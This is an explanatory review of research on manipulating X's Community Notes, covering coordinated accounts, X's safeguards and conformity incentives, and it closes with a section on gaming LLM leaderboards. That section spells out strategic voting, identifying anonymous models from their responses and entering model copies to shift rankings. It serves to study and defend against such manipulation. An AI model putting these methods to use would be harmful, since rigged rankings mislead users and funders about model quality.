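The 10.7 percent and $30.50 figures apply only to the core algorithm. X adds several safeguards to it.

X can look for accounts that rate together in unusual ways, then drop their ratings or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes change a lot. Ten accounts that cooperate once may be hard to detect, but they become easier to detect if they work together on many notes. X may also discard ratings from honest people who often agree. A related check recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. Notes that then score too low must wait for more ratings.

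X also requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero, and sometimes requires more. This delays good notes that few people on one side have seen. The requirement stops a brigade whose members all share a viewpoint, but it does little against an attacker who feigns viewpoints, because that attacker already has accounts on both sides.

The newest safeguard uses ratings that X itself requests from a sample of contributors. X calculates a second score from these ratings alone and doesn't display the note if the two scores differ too much. This has the same effect as random selection in a survey. If X asked 1 percent of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the estimated cost from $30.50 to about $3,000.

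Anyone can still rate any note under this check, and it is designed not to slow down ratings. But it needs enough solicited ratings to work. Laprevotte examined 11,498 notes that X hadn't displayed but would have under a proposed rule. Only 5.5 percent had the three solicited ratings he required to judge their quality. X introduced the check before *Gaming Consensus* came out, but the paper doesn't measure how much the check reduces the share of vulnerable notes.

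The researchers also considered defences with higher costs:

| Defence | How it would hinder an attacker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the code and ratings secret | Makes viewpoints and scores harder to predict | Outsiders can no longer check the system |
| Stricter identity checks | Makes accounts more expensive | Excludes some legitimate contributors |
| Puzzles that block bots | Makes ratings harder to automate | Fewer and slower ratings |
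| A higher threshold or more required ratings | Requires more accounts | Fewer good notes appear, and they appear later |
| More than one viewpoint scale | Makes broad agreement harder to feign | May treat differences in tone or humour as political divides |

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that posts get about 50 percent fewer reposts if a fact-checking note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10 percent fewer if it appears after about 48 hours.

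### Simulations with other assumptions

*Gaming Consensus* examines how a few accounts could get one chosen note displayed. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask what share of raters could suppress a whole category of helpful notes. They simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, so they knew which notes were really helpful, and generated the honest ratings from the algorithm's equation.

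The algorithm made many mistakes even when everyone was honest, and much of the problem came from having too few ratings. In a small test where every rater judged every note, it failed to publish only 1.3 percent of the helpful notes. When the number of ratings per note matched the real data, it failed to publish roughly 40 percent or more of them.

Truong and colleagues then added raters who tried to suppress helpful notes from one side. When these raters made up about 20 percent of the total, none of the targeted notes appeared, while notes from the other side were hardly affected. In some polarised populations, 5 percent was enough to suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes. Their copy of X's data contained about 1.15 million raters, so 5 percent would be around 58,000 people. That is far more than the ten accounts in *Gaming Consensus* because these raters spread their effort over thousands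 of notes instead of concentrating on one.

Giving some raters more weight than others might reduce both problems. The standard algorithm adjusts for raters' leniency and viewpoint, then gives everyone equal influence on a note's score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) gives more influence to people whose past ratings closely follow the notes' estimated scores. It replaces *i*ₙ in the equation with *ρ*ᵤ*i*ₙ, where *ρ*ᵤ measures how strongly a rater responds to quality. The least responsive 1 percent of raters get less than half the usual weight, and the most responsive 1 percent get about one and a half times the usual weight.

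They tested this on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Their method needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy. But they judged accuracy by how close each method came to its own later estimate, so a method that converged quickly on a wrong estimate would also have done well. A more convincing test used invented notes of known quality. When 30 percent of raters ignored quality, the new method's squared error was about a quarter lower than the standard method's.

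Goyal and colleagues also simulated coordinated attacks. They formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 real raters and changed the data so that each group gave the lowest rating to highly rated notes from the opposing side. With their method, the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores was 8 to 39 percent smaller than with the standard method. Taking the square root to return to the original rating scale, the reduction is only about 4 to 22 percent, so the method weakens these attacks but does not stop them.

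Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that, as with the influence limiter, someone could earn a good reputation honestly and then use it to attack a few notes.

Laprevotte (2026) keeps the core algorithm and adds a second way for a note to qualify. The new rule compares a note with earlier ones on eight measures of how much support and opposition it has from each side. It approves the note if its evidence is at least as strong on every measure as that of five notes X has already displayed. It rejects the note if an earlier note that X rated "Not Helpful" had evidence at least as strong. The note must also still qualify after one more strongly opposed rating.

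Laprevotte replayed this rule on 857,256 real notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It approved 75 percent of the notes that X had displayed, a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X's system did. It also approved 35,945 notes that X had not displayed. Raters whom X chose at random scored these about as highly as the notes that only X's system had approved.

He then simulated attacks by established accounts, using his own approximation of the core algorithm and leaving out most of X's other safeguards. The combined system shows a note if either the core algorithm or the new rule approves it.

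| Accounts | Hidden notes promoted, core only | Hidden notes promoted, combined | Displayed notes suppressed, core only | Displayed notes suppressed, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 17.7% | 66.4% | 52.5% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

The new rule approves a note that passes either of two tests, which makes it easier for attackers to promote notes and harder to suppress them. A stricter version lowers the share of notes that five accounts can promote from 17.7 to 11.9 percent, but it approves only 19,927 extra notes and loses most of the gain in speed. With 20 accounts, the choice of rule makes little difference.

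The single account in the first row can have such a large effect because many displayed notes score only slightly above 0.40. This is the same threshold problem as with the motocross track. X removes some displayed notes only when they fall to 0.39, but that buffer is small.

### What has happened on the real platform

Records of real ratings show that many notes lose their "Helpful" status, but they do not show that anyone coordinated to cause this. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2 percent later lost this status and disappeared.

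The number of ratings rose by 39 percent when a note appeared. Over the next four hours, people whose past ratings resembled those of the note's author became more supportive on average, and people with opposing records became less supportive. Both changes were larger for notes that later disappeared. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without opponents' later ratings, scores rose more for notes that had disappeared than for those that had stayed.

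Chuai and colleagues think polarised or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does. However, removing opponents' ratings would raise a note's score whether or not those ratings were honest. Some notes would also have disappeared without any change in raters' behaviour. X displays a note when its score first crosses 0.40. Sometimes a note crosses that threshold because of lucky early ratings, and later ratings bring its score back down. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

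### Does penalising disagreement reward conformity?

X also judges raters by how often they agree with its final decisions. One filter excludes people whose ratings match the outcome less than two-thirds of the time. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, it removed most bad raters when they were rare. It failed once about 12 percent of raters consistently marked down helpful notes from both sides, because those raters changed the outcomes that everyone's ratings were compared with.

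In September 2022, X introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches the outcome and falls when it doesn't. Contributors need a high enough score to write notes. This has the same drawback as paying people for agreement.

Alimohammadi and colleagues model each rating as a compromise between the contributor's own opinion and the outcome she expects. Suppose a contributor thinks a note deserves 0.2 but expects the outcome to be 0.8. If she puts three-quarters of the weight on her own opinion, she reports

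0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

They assume that people give their own opinion less weight on controversial topics, where disagreement would be most informative.

They then compared real ratings before and after Rating Impact. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and the average distance of minority raters from the centre fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how closely their viewpoints matched those of the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of posts whose first note became "Helpful" rose less on controversial topics (from 6.1 to 12.6 percent) than on others (from 6.2 to 19.9 percent).

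This is what one would expect if people had started to conform, but there are other explanations. Community Notes opened to the wider public within weeks of the change, and X relaxed its definition of "Helpful" at about the same time. The algorithm estimates each person's viewpoint relative to everyone else's ratings, so newcomers can shift that estimate even if the person's own behaviour stays the same. Alimohammadi and colleagues did find a larger shift among existing users than among new ones, which supports their interpretation. But a weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that people had become less partisan, which would be desirable in a fact-checking system.

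To avoid rewarding agreement, one proposal gives more weight to people whose ratings are predictable once the algorithm has accounted for their leniency and viewpoint. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority would then keep their influence. This weighting lowered the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7 percent.

Goyal and colleagues object that predictable raters don't necessarily have good judgment. A strict partisan is very predictable, and so is someone who calls every note helpful. In their data, weighting raters by predictability gave the most influence to people with extreme viewpoints. It could also favour accounts that consistently feign a viewpoint.

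Their own method could also be accused of rewarding conformity, since it favours people whose ratings track the notes' estimated scores. They reply that the algorithm attributes political disagreement to viewpoint and doesn't penalise it. An expert who spots an error that everyone else has missed gains influence if later raters come to agree. This defence is reasonable if the truth spreads in time, but if it doesn't, the expert loses influence for rating the note correctly.

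### Votes on language-model leaderboards

Public leaderboards such as LMArena rank language models by visitors' votes. A visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site then scores each model using the *Bradley–Terry model*, which researchers also use to model raters' choices in RLHF. The rankings affect which models people use and which companies get funding, so the votes in effect stand for the preferences of everyone who might use the models.

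In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated manipulation on about 100,000 real votes from LMArena, covering 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and some could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000. As Min and colleagues had already found, votes on comparisons that don't involve the favoured model can also help it, because they change its rivals' scores.

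Leaderboards hide the models' names to prevent targeted voting, but anonymity is hard to guarantee when visitors can write any prompt they like. Fleisig and colleagues could identify models with public weights from their responses with over 80 percent precision. Manipulators can also succeed without identifying the models. If the model they want to promote is unusually good in one language, for example, they can ask all their questions in that language and vote honestly.

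A company might also gain by entering copies of other models, because Bradley–Terry scores implicitly follow the Borda count, which gives a model a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Suppose five people prefer model A to model B, and six prefer B to A. B wins by 6 points to 5. Then someone adds model C, which the first five people rank between A and B and the other six rank last. A now wins by 16 points to 12, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. In the simulations, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised the favoured one by up to 15 places, and combining all the methods raised a model by up to 45 places.

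These results come from adding simulated votes and models to past data, so they don't show that anyone has rigged a leaderboard. Singh and colleagues criticize actual practice, arguing that private testing before release and uneven access to data have given some companies an advantage on LMArena. This advantage wouldn't require dishonest votes, and its size is disputed.
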